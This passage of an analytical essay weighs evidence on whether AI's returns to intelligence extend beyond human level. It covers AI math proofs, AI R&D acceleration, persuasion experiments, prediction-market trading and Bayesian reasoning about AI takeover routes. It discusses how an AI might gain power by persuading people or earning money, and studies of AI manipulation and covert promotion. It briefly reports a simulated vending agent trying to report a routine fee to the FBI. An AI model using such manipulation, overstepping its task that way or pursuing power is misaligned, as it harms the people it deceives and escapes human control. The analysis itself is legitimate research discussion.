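
gates, where a is a positive constant. That grows slightly faster than the list itself. For general circuits, researchers had been trying since the early 1970s to prove anything better than growth in proportion to n for a problem of this sort. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir doubts that anyone there had noticed what it meant. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Zamir thinks it may matter more than the theorem about matrices.

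The model therefore did much more than calculate. It connected two distant problems, and it proved a theorem that experts had tried to prove for decades, as a step toward another result.

### Better ideas or more attempts

The proofs don't by themselves measure returns to intelligence, because OpenAI used unusually large resources. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes effort cost millions of dollars. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), an average of 13 million each. People might have found the same proof with that much effort.

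A simple model shows how quality and quantity can stand in for each other. Suppose each of N agents works alone and has a probability q of finding the proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If 10,000 agents work independently and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. If each agent's chance is one in ten million, the figure falls to 0.1 per cent. A better model raises each agent's chance and a bigger budget pays for more agents, so someone who sees only the finished proof can't tell whether the model or the budget was responsible. However, adding agents helps only if someone can pick out a correct answer from thousands of wrong ones. In mathematics, the proof-checking program Lean can do that, but a government with 10,000 different plans for ending a war would have no such program to check them.

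People steered the agents. OpenAI's staff told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a blowup. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. After nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful insights from group to group. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that the AI used. Alpöge and Buckmaster had also solved a version of the Euler problem before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

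The Euler result is hard to explain by the quantity of work alone. A hundred agents working for 50 hours put in 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. An agent writes much faster than a person, so counting hours understates the agents' work, but specialists had spent far more than two and a half years on the question.

The best description of an AI's idea comes from an earlier and smaller result. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a better one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom says a person would have needed a lot of time, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the wish to extend the old construction to more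 exotic number systems, and a good knowledge of a specialised theory about those systems. Bloom credits the AI with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. The patience is a matter of quantity, while the breadth is something mathematicians have collectively but rarely as individuals.

Will Sawin of Princeton points to a step that looks more like insight. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to choose one richer number system and take ever larger pieces of it, but this only gives Erdős's figure again. The model kept the size of the piece fixed and moved to a richer system each time, and Sawin writes that it wasn't obvious to anyone why this should work. Brute force also seems to have been unnecessary. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* describes a later study which found that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, could reproduce the result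 by itself in eight attempts. That is good evidence for a high q, provided the model had not learned the solution from the published proof.

In his account of the Riemann proof, quoted at length in TheZvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. He chose two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and steered towards a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument builds on an older proof of an analogous statement, which relies on counting how many times a root repeats. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, so the new proof instead uses long chains of an operation called a theta lift. Claude suggested how long the chains should be (√X for a sum over X numbers).

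The Riemann hypothesis also allows a rough comparison between models. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Three months later the proof existed. A better model probably accounts for part of the difference, but Alpöge's guidance may account for much of it, and nobody has published how much computing each attempt used. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo also has a 900-page draft proof that makes no use of AI. If Masullo can repair its gaps, people were closer to proving this theorem than they seemed.

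### What a proof leaves out

These results are strong evidence against a general ceiling on the returns to intelligence at the human level. Open-ended research is as demanding as any intellectual work people do, and greater ability still brought returns beyond the level of the best human researchers.

Mathematics is closer to the open world than chess is, because mathematicians have no fixed list of legal moves. The model that improved on Erdős's grid applied number theory to a problem about dots on paper, much as German chemists used nitrogen from the air to replace imported nitrates. In other respects, mathematics resembles a game. It doesn't depend on luck or secrets, and no opponent changes the theorem to prevent a proof. A failed attempt uses some computing but leaves the problem unchanged. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics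 and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Checking is also unusually easy in mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the proof fills 175,187 files and that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it. People can rely on it anyway, because the statement of the hypothesis is short and written by people, and several independent programs confirmed that the files prove it. This is an extreme case of Barak and Edelman's point that people can use good ideas they could never have come up with. But this kind of checking works only when people can write down in advance exactly what they want. Nobody can do that for a good foreign policy, or even for a good drug, which has to be safe in ways its makers may not have thought to specify.

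### Results per experiment

In most of science, an idea has to wait for a test. The useful question is how much more a better model gets out of each one. Let r be the number of useful results divided by the number of experiments, when a model chooses the experiments and the laboratory, its budget, the problems and the standard of success all stay the same. Then

$$k = \frac{r_{\text{new model}}}{r_{\text{old model}}}$$

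is the k of the earlier bottleneck formula. If an old model needs 100 tests for each success and a new one needs 20, k is 5, and a laboratory that can run 1,000 tests a month goes from 10 successes to 50 without buying anything.

Most published figures on AI in mathematics and experimental science don't measure the returns to intelligence. A laboratory's output may double because its budget doubled, and a success rate may be high because the problems were easy.

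OpenAI's protein-design results provide half of what the ratio requires. In November 2026, the company reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised software for this. The aim was to make proteins that bind to five chosen targets, which is often the first step towards a drug, and about 11 per cent of the designs did. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a laboratory that makes twenty has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one that binds.

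To calculate k, we would also need an older model's success rate on the same five targets in the same laboratory. If that rate was 1 per cent, k is 11, and if it was 10 per cent, k is barely above 1. Specialised biology models also helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11 per cent success rate doesn't measure general intelligence alone. Since no model can exceed one success per test, a future model could improve on this rate by a factor of nine at most. Larger gains would have to come from harder targets or from skipping later stages of the work.

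Drugs usually fail in the later stages of testing. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, found that 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI had passed phase I trials, which mainly test safety, a rate well above the usual one. In phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, 4 out of 10 passed, which is about the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true figure could lie anywhere between 12 and 74 per cent. If the pattern is real, the software of that period was good at designing safe molecules but no better than other methods at identifying which ones would cure a disease.

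Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a deadly scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, the 18 who took the largest single dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while patients on a placebo lost an average of 20. This is only one drug, and the trial was small. Treating the patients and measuring the effect also took twelve weeks, and a more intelligent drug designer would have had to wait just as long.

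Automated laboratories aim to shorten the delay by having robots run experiments around the clock. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had increased the number of experiments, but the software that interpreted the results was not good enough to identify what they had made. Even a perfect robot would increase the number of experiments per day without changing r, unless something also chose the experiments better.

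One old study comes close to measuring k. In *Functional Genomic Hypothesis Generation and Experimentation by a Robot Scientist* (2004), Ross King and colleagues let software decide which experiments a robot should run to find out what certain yeast genes do. Its choices cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, but it did only about as well as people. Choosing experiments well can clearly cut costs by a factor of 100 compared with choosing at random, but people already achieve most of that saving on a problem like this one, where the researchers had supplied a fixed list of possible explanations. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the models of 2026 on a problem without such a list.

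### AI research and its computing bottleneck

AI research is an experimental science. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it in a data centre, where computing time is scarce. AI companies use their own models as researchers, so this field has offered the best chance to see what better AI can add.

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95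 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration in progress. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, although that number is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress sped up while the growth of a main input did not, which is closer to a measurement of k than anything from biology, but it is still not k because training is only one use of computing. If Anthropic also gave its researchers far more computing for small experiments, each experiment may have yielded no more than before. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

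The finding does provide some evidence against one account of the bottleneck. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model better algorithms as a by-product of spending on computing, an assumption that rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If their model is right, progress shouldn't double unless computing also grows faster. Either AI labour adds something that the model leaves out, or computing for experiments did grow faster and the public version of METR's report doesn't show it.

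In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. The estimate could still be consistent with a doubling for the company as a whole, because by the earlier bottleneck formula, making 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast would double the overall pace.

The effect looks smaller in OpenAI's figures. The Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that the daily work AI agents do for each researcher grew elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days. Yet on OpenAI's version of the benchmark index, frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than an outside estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Most of the extra agents arrived near the end of the period, so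 the index may not yet reflect their effect.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey that gives a rough estimate of how much computing coding agents are worth. Researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing. Someone who would only just accept that trade thinks 70 units of computing with agents are as good as 100 without, which implies that agents make each unit about 1.43 times as productive. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical swap, from people who enjoy using the agents, but they do estimate the value of agents in computing. The number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), can't isolate that value, because OpenAI's researchers also had more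 computing by then.

### Tasks that are easy to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI's results in mathematics are weak evidence of how well it handles open-ended tasks, and they become more misleading as it proves more theorems.

Mathematics fits the claim well. So does biology, in a way, since AI seems to have helped more with making molecules that pass a defined test than with knowing what will cure people. AI research is a better test, because it mixes both sorts of work in one organisation. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete a task without help, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further figures by type of work:

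| Work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The order doesn't fit the claim. Serving code comes last, even though it is fairly easy to check whether it produces the right output fast enough. Communication is hard to score and comes near the top. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that success in communication may only mean that nobody complained, and that serving code has to run on a lot of expensive hardware before anyone knows how it behaves. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that the success rates of different jobs aren't comparable, so the table can't confirm the claim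 either.

Agents are also improving quickly at messy work. From March to October, their success rate on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark results are improving faster still, which would mean the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that agents inside OpenAI could complete at least four times in five grew much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. Naam attributes this difference to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark. METR similarly warns that its own index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

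This is the best support for a growing chasm, but as OpenAI points out, researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate will understate progress if they give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to hand over only what agents do well.

People are still better than AI at choosing what to work on, perhaps the most open-ended part of research. OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack research taste. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited it with key insights, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. Two months and a few interviews are too little to establish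 a trend, but a permanent chasm would rule out change in this direction.

The matrix proof also required taste, because nobody asked the model for a theorem about checking lists and it had to select that theorem as one worth having. It could learn to make such choices because the whole chain of steps ended in a result that could be checked. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI.

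Yudkowsky's category would cover much of the open world, where many outcomes are clear once they have happened. A proof differs from most of these because it is easy to check and another attempt takes almost no resources. A protein design is also easy to check, but each attempt requires a laboratory test, and testing a drug takes years and requires patients. The outcome of a coup is usually clear within days, but nobody can attempt 10,000 coups and keep only the successful one.

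## Persuading people and making money

A coup also needs people to carry it out, as does almost any other route to power. An agent may predict exactly what soldiers, voters or customers will do and still be unable to get them to do anything else. Let a be the action an agent takes, s the way the world turns out, and u(a, s) how well the agent then does. Knowing s in advance is worth

$$V = E_s\left[\max_a u(a,s)\right] - \max_a E_s\left[u(a,s)\right].$$

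The first term is the average result for an agent that learns s before it acts, and the second is the best average it can get without knowing s. If only one action is possible, the terms are equal and a perfect forecast is worth nothing, as when someone locked in a cellar learns when the river will flood it.

Good forecasts don't automatically persuade other people either. Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. Alexander's movement is putting money and energy into such a treaty, and he admits on Astral Codex Ten that he hasn't given up on it. He suspects the question is too unusual for these systems, which is reasonable, but it means their accuracy had no effect on what he did.

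A program with little more than an internet connection has two obvious ways to get things done. It can talk people into helping, or it can earn money and pay them.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

Early debates between people and AI were fairly even. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opposing side by 81 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 161), compared with a human opponent who didn't have them. This odds ratio of 1.81 means that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64 per cent (1.81/2.81) of the comparisons that weren't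 ties. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 per cent, which could easily have been chance.

After correcting a calculation error, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported that GPT-4's results with and without personal data did not differ significantly (P = 0.07). Salvi and colleagues had originally said that personal data made the difference.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, also found little benefit from personal data. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, usually for about nine minutes. They rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100 before and after. Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points to the shift in agreement. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped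 more, shifting agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

None of this established whether AI could beat skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the top tenth of 1,154 entrants to a persuasion tournament, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They also included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

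| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and no estimate exceeded the AI average.

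Much of the lead comes from how fast the AI models write. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues brought 43 debaters back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. When the AI was limited to roughly human length and speed, the gap was 0.0 points (confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6).

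Per message, the AI was about as persuasive as a very good debater. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are already close to the limit of persuasion. The AI still has an advantage, though, because an AI seeking power would have no reason to type slowly. People could make up some of the difference with a file of prepared answers, which would surely count among the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor allow them. The debaters couldn't paste from such a file because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text.

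Speed helped because it let the AI make more claims. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims each, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims, and the share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had made things up.

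### More capable models and fading effects

If persuasion had high returns to intelligence, better models should persuade much better. The evidence is mixed. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared written messages from 24 models and found sharply diminishing returns to model size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on the subject, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

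Conversation leaves more room for improvement. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model with ten times as much computing added 1.59 points. At that rate, ten more points would take about two million times as much computing. But two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Gaining 3.5 points from computing alone would take a 160-fold increase. Persuasiveness could therefore rise quickly with a model's ability even if it rises slowly with computing.

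General ability also doesn't reliably predict persuasiveness, although *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between the two. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that all four models in their first experiment beat campaign videos on immigration, raising support by 19 to 22 percentage points compared with 13.5 for the videos. Grok 4 was the weakest of the four, even though it had recently scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a very hard academic exam. The comparison with videos also mixes persuasive skill with format, because a video lasts a minute at most and can't respond to the viewer.

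The scale also has a ceiling. Someone who already agrees at 80 out of 100 can move up by only 20 points, however good the argument is. So these experiments could miss a difference between a good persuader and a superhuman one, especially on questions where many people already agree.

The effects also fade. A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study kept 36 to 42 per cent of the initial shift. Hackenburg and colleagues went back five to ten months later to the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and newer models. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If people had kept losing 60 per cent of the remaining effect every month, only 1 per cent of the AI's effect would have been left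 after five months, rather than about a seventh.

An AI could talk to people repeatedly. If each monthly conversation added 12.9 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the effect would build up towards 12.9/(1 - 0.4), or 21.5 points. Nobody has tested this over months, and a shorter experiment gives some reason for doubt. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people answered a ten-question quiz while a persuader pushed them towards the right or the wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started about 13 points ahead of paid human persuaders in how often people followed it, but lost about a point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had firmly rejected one of its false arguments, they followed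 it 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. Rejecting a human persuader's false argument made no such difference.

AI persuasion is also limited by how many people will talk to the AI. The participants in these studies were paid to have a conversation, and most voters would not volunteer to discuss housing policy with a chatbot for 15 minutes. If both sides in a campaign have the same AI, its advantages might also cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence would then pass to whoever decides which positions the models argue for.

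### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. This is narrower than claiming that AI can't out-argue people. People usually give up nothing by changing their minds about a government policy, so the opinion studies are weak evidence for or against the prediction.

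Liu and colleagues' quiz comes closer, because participants earned money for correct answers. They got 70.2 per cent right working alone, 62.4 per cent when a human persuader tried to mislead them, and 55.1 per cent when Claude did. Claude therefore cost people more money than human persuaders did. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants without training. The people who were misled also thought they were choosing the right answer, which is different from knowingly giving up what is good for them, and the prediction could refer to either.

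Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any of it to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3. Claude was much better than the professionals at getting people to give money, but few people would say that giving 21 pence to a children's charity was against their interests. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude's group nor the canvassers' group gave detectably more than the control group.

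Getting people to act may also be a different skill from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI tried to get them to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second experiment, the AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI that needed recruits might therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to try to convert opponents.

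In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 keen readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent did, and clear "Sponsored" labels reduced this only to 55.5 per cent. When the chatbot was told to hide the promotion, 40.7 per cent still picked one, and hardly anyone could identify the promoted books. Yet people valued these books as much as other people valued theirs, judging by how many turned down a dollar to keep them. The study shows how easily a chatbot can steer a choice when the options are about equally good, but it did not compare the chatbot with a human salesperson.

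A strict test of the prediction would compare how well AI and trained people can talk someone into real harm, but researchers can't ethically run it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore used invented investment funds and food supplements to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model made people more willing to stake a small bonus on an investment plan than written cards did, but its results on health were less consistent. How often it used tricks such as appeals to fear didn't reliably predict its success. Fraud records would involve real harm, but they lack the random assignment of an experiment.

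### From $35 to $1.94 million

A prediction market lets a forecaster act on a forecast without persuading anybody. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events. That is a 55,000-fold gain, or a doubling roughly every two weeks. Better thinking turned almost no money into a fortune, which is what the first step of a takeover story requires.

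Another seven months at the same rate would have produced more than $100 billion. When Alexander asked whether that was possible, the developer said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it. A small model shows how the same ability can produce both results. Let W be the trader's wealth, r the rate of profit, and K the most money that mispriced bets can absorb at one time. Then

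$$\frac{dW}{dt} = r\,\min(W, K).$$

While W is below K, wealth grows exponentially. Above K, the trader earns the same amount each day. Suppose K is $100,000 and the profit is 5.3 per cent a day, which would double a small stake in about two weeks. Someone who already had $1.94 million would then make $5,300 a day, or about $1.1 million in seven months. His wealth would grow by a factor of less than 1.6, although the same skill had earlier multiplied $35 by 55,000. He is in the same position as the air force that has run out of planes, and a trader with better forecasts would soon reach the same limit.

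In reality K also shrinks, because other people are building similar systems. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI to dominate these markets soon. A trader profits by being better than whoever takes the other side of the bet, so if everyone has an equally good AI, nobody makes much. The returns curve assumes that opponents stay the same, but those on Kalshi changed within a year.

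A very capable agent might respond by moving to a bigger market. The founder of FutureSearch told Alexander that its AI was beating the stock market by 25 per cent, and the stock market can absorb far more money than Kalshi. For a takeover, how much an agent earned from its first opportunity matters less than whether it could keep finding new ones faster than it used them up.

We also probably heard about this trader only because he did so well. According to the Hindustan Times, his return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and people rarely write articles about ordinary returns. If market prices are fair, a bettor without any skill has at most a 1 in M chance of ever multiplying a stake M-fold, since a higher chance would make betting profitable on average. The limit for a 55,000-fold gain is therefore 1 in 55,000, so if a million people bet in the way that made such a gain most likely,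 about 18 of them could get it by luck.

Few people bet like that, and Preseen's system has had other successes, including first place in a Metaculus tournament on finance, so skill is the more likely explanation. But the size of the win is a poor measure of that skill. FutureSearch's AI beat Preseen's in the summer Metaculus Cup, coming fifth, yet it had gained only 6 per cent since June on its initial $100,000 on Kalshi. A list of every account an AI firm had opened, including the losing ones, would be much better evidence than its best account.

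### Running a shop and striking a bargain

Running a business takes longer than placing a bet and leaves more chances to go wrong. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock and price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Yet every model failed in some runs, including one in which Claude mistook the machine's $2 daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

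In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy would make around $63,000, so there was still much room for improvement. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably earn more, but the customers and suppliers are still simulated.

Bargaining allows a cleaner comparison, because two agents can start with the same resources. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf, and in some runs Anthropic randomly assigned people a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model got better prices, typically by a few dollars an item, and people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. This is a positive return to ability with money and time held fixed, but only between two models at or below human level.

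The nearest thing to a political test is an older result from a game. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then try to conquer Europe. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Its opponents could ally against it, as in real politics, but they didn't know it was a program, and they had all agreed to the rules.

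No AI well above the human level has pursued a political or commercial aim for years against people who knew about it and had money, lawyers and AI systems of their own. Summer's seven months on Kalshi may be the closest case. A person was in charge throughout, and at first nobody was trying to stop him in particular. Then other people built similar AIs and competed for the same bets.

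## How far each kind of evidence should move belief

Theo Summer's profits on Kalshi are weak evidence about whether the returns to intelligence continue far above the human level. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis. Someone with a good AI would probably make a fortune on Kalshi whether the returns continue or stop near the human level, because even a system no wiser than the best people can search far more markets than they can.

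The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Let R be the hypothesis that returns continue far above the human range in the domains that confer power, such as persuasion, business and strategy. Let C be the hypothesis that they reach a ceiling near the human level. (A shortage of some other input would look like a ceiling until someone ended it, so C includes that case here.) For an observation E,

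$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid C)}.$$

Suppose E is that an AI clearly outperforms the best people at some task, and that E has probability 0.8 under R and 0.2 under C. The likelihood ratio is 4, so someone who starts at even odds moves to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent belief in R. A failure would move the same person to 20 per cent.

Surprise is a poor guide to the size of the likelihood ratio. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one within a year. That is a good reason to expect faster progress, but the early date would have surprised people who expect a ceiling on the returns to intelligence in politics about as much as people who don't.

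### When the tested domain may be different

The jump to 80 per cent assumes that the tested task has the same kind of curve as the domains that confer power. Let t be the chance that it does. If it doesn't, suppose that its own curve is equally likely to keep rising or to have a ceiling, whatever happens elsewhere. A success then has a probability of 0.5, halfway between 0.8 and 0.2. With t at 0.3,

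$$P(E\mid R) = 0.3\times0.8 + 0.7\times0.5 = 0.59,$$

$$P(E\mid C) = 0.3\times0.2 + 0.7\times0.5 = 0.41.$$

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.44, and belief in R rises only to 59 per cent.

More successes in the same kind of domain soon stop helping. Suppose there have been so many that we know for certain that the tested domain's curve keeps rising. Under R, this would be the case if the domain transfers, and half the time if it doesn't, which gives a probability of t + (1 − t)/2, or (1 + t)/2. Under C, it could only be the case if the domain doesn't transfer, which gives (1 − t)/2. These two probabilities add up to 1, so for someone who started at even odds, belief in R is

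$$\frac{1+t}{2}.$$

With t at 0.3, the cap is 65 per cent. Before we are certain about the tested domain, let q be our belief that its curve keeps rising. Belief in R is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + t\left(q-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

| Successes in one kind of domain | 1 | 2 | 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that this domain's curve keeps rising | 80% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Belief in R | 59% | 63.2% | 64.5% | 65% |

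Failures have a matching limit. However many there are, belief in R can't fall below (1 − t)/2, or 35 per cent.

For ordinary chess, t might be about 0.05, which puts the cap at 52.5 per cent. It should be somewhat higher for handicap chess, because one side starts short of resources, but another million games would not raise it, because they would come from the same domain. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects that within two years AI forecasting will give a decisive answer about other skills as well. Its results may well be decisive about forecasting, but they would need a t of at least 0.8 to move anyone from even odds to 90 per cent about the domains that confer power.

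Evidence from a new kind of domain can raise belief above the cap. If two domains each have a 0.3 chance of transferring, independently of each other, one success in each multiplies the odds by 1.44 twice and raises belief in R to 67 per cent, which is more than unlimited successes in one domain could achieve. Unlimited successes in both would raise it to 78 per cent.

Success in several domains should move belief further when the domains are independent. Mathematics and programming both allow quick checks and easy second attempts. If that is why AI does so well at mathematics, it probably explains programming too, and the two should count as one kind of domain.

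We can also learn about t by comparing domains. AI has gone far past the best people in mathematics, is roughly level with them in forecasting, and was about as persuasive as elite debaters once researchers limited its speed. If the three domains' curves really differ, that is a reason to expect less transfer to a fourth. But the curves may only look different because AI reached the human level in mathematics sooner.

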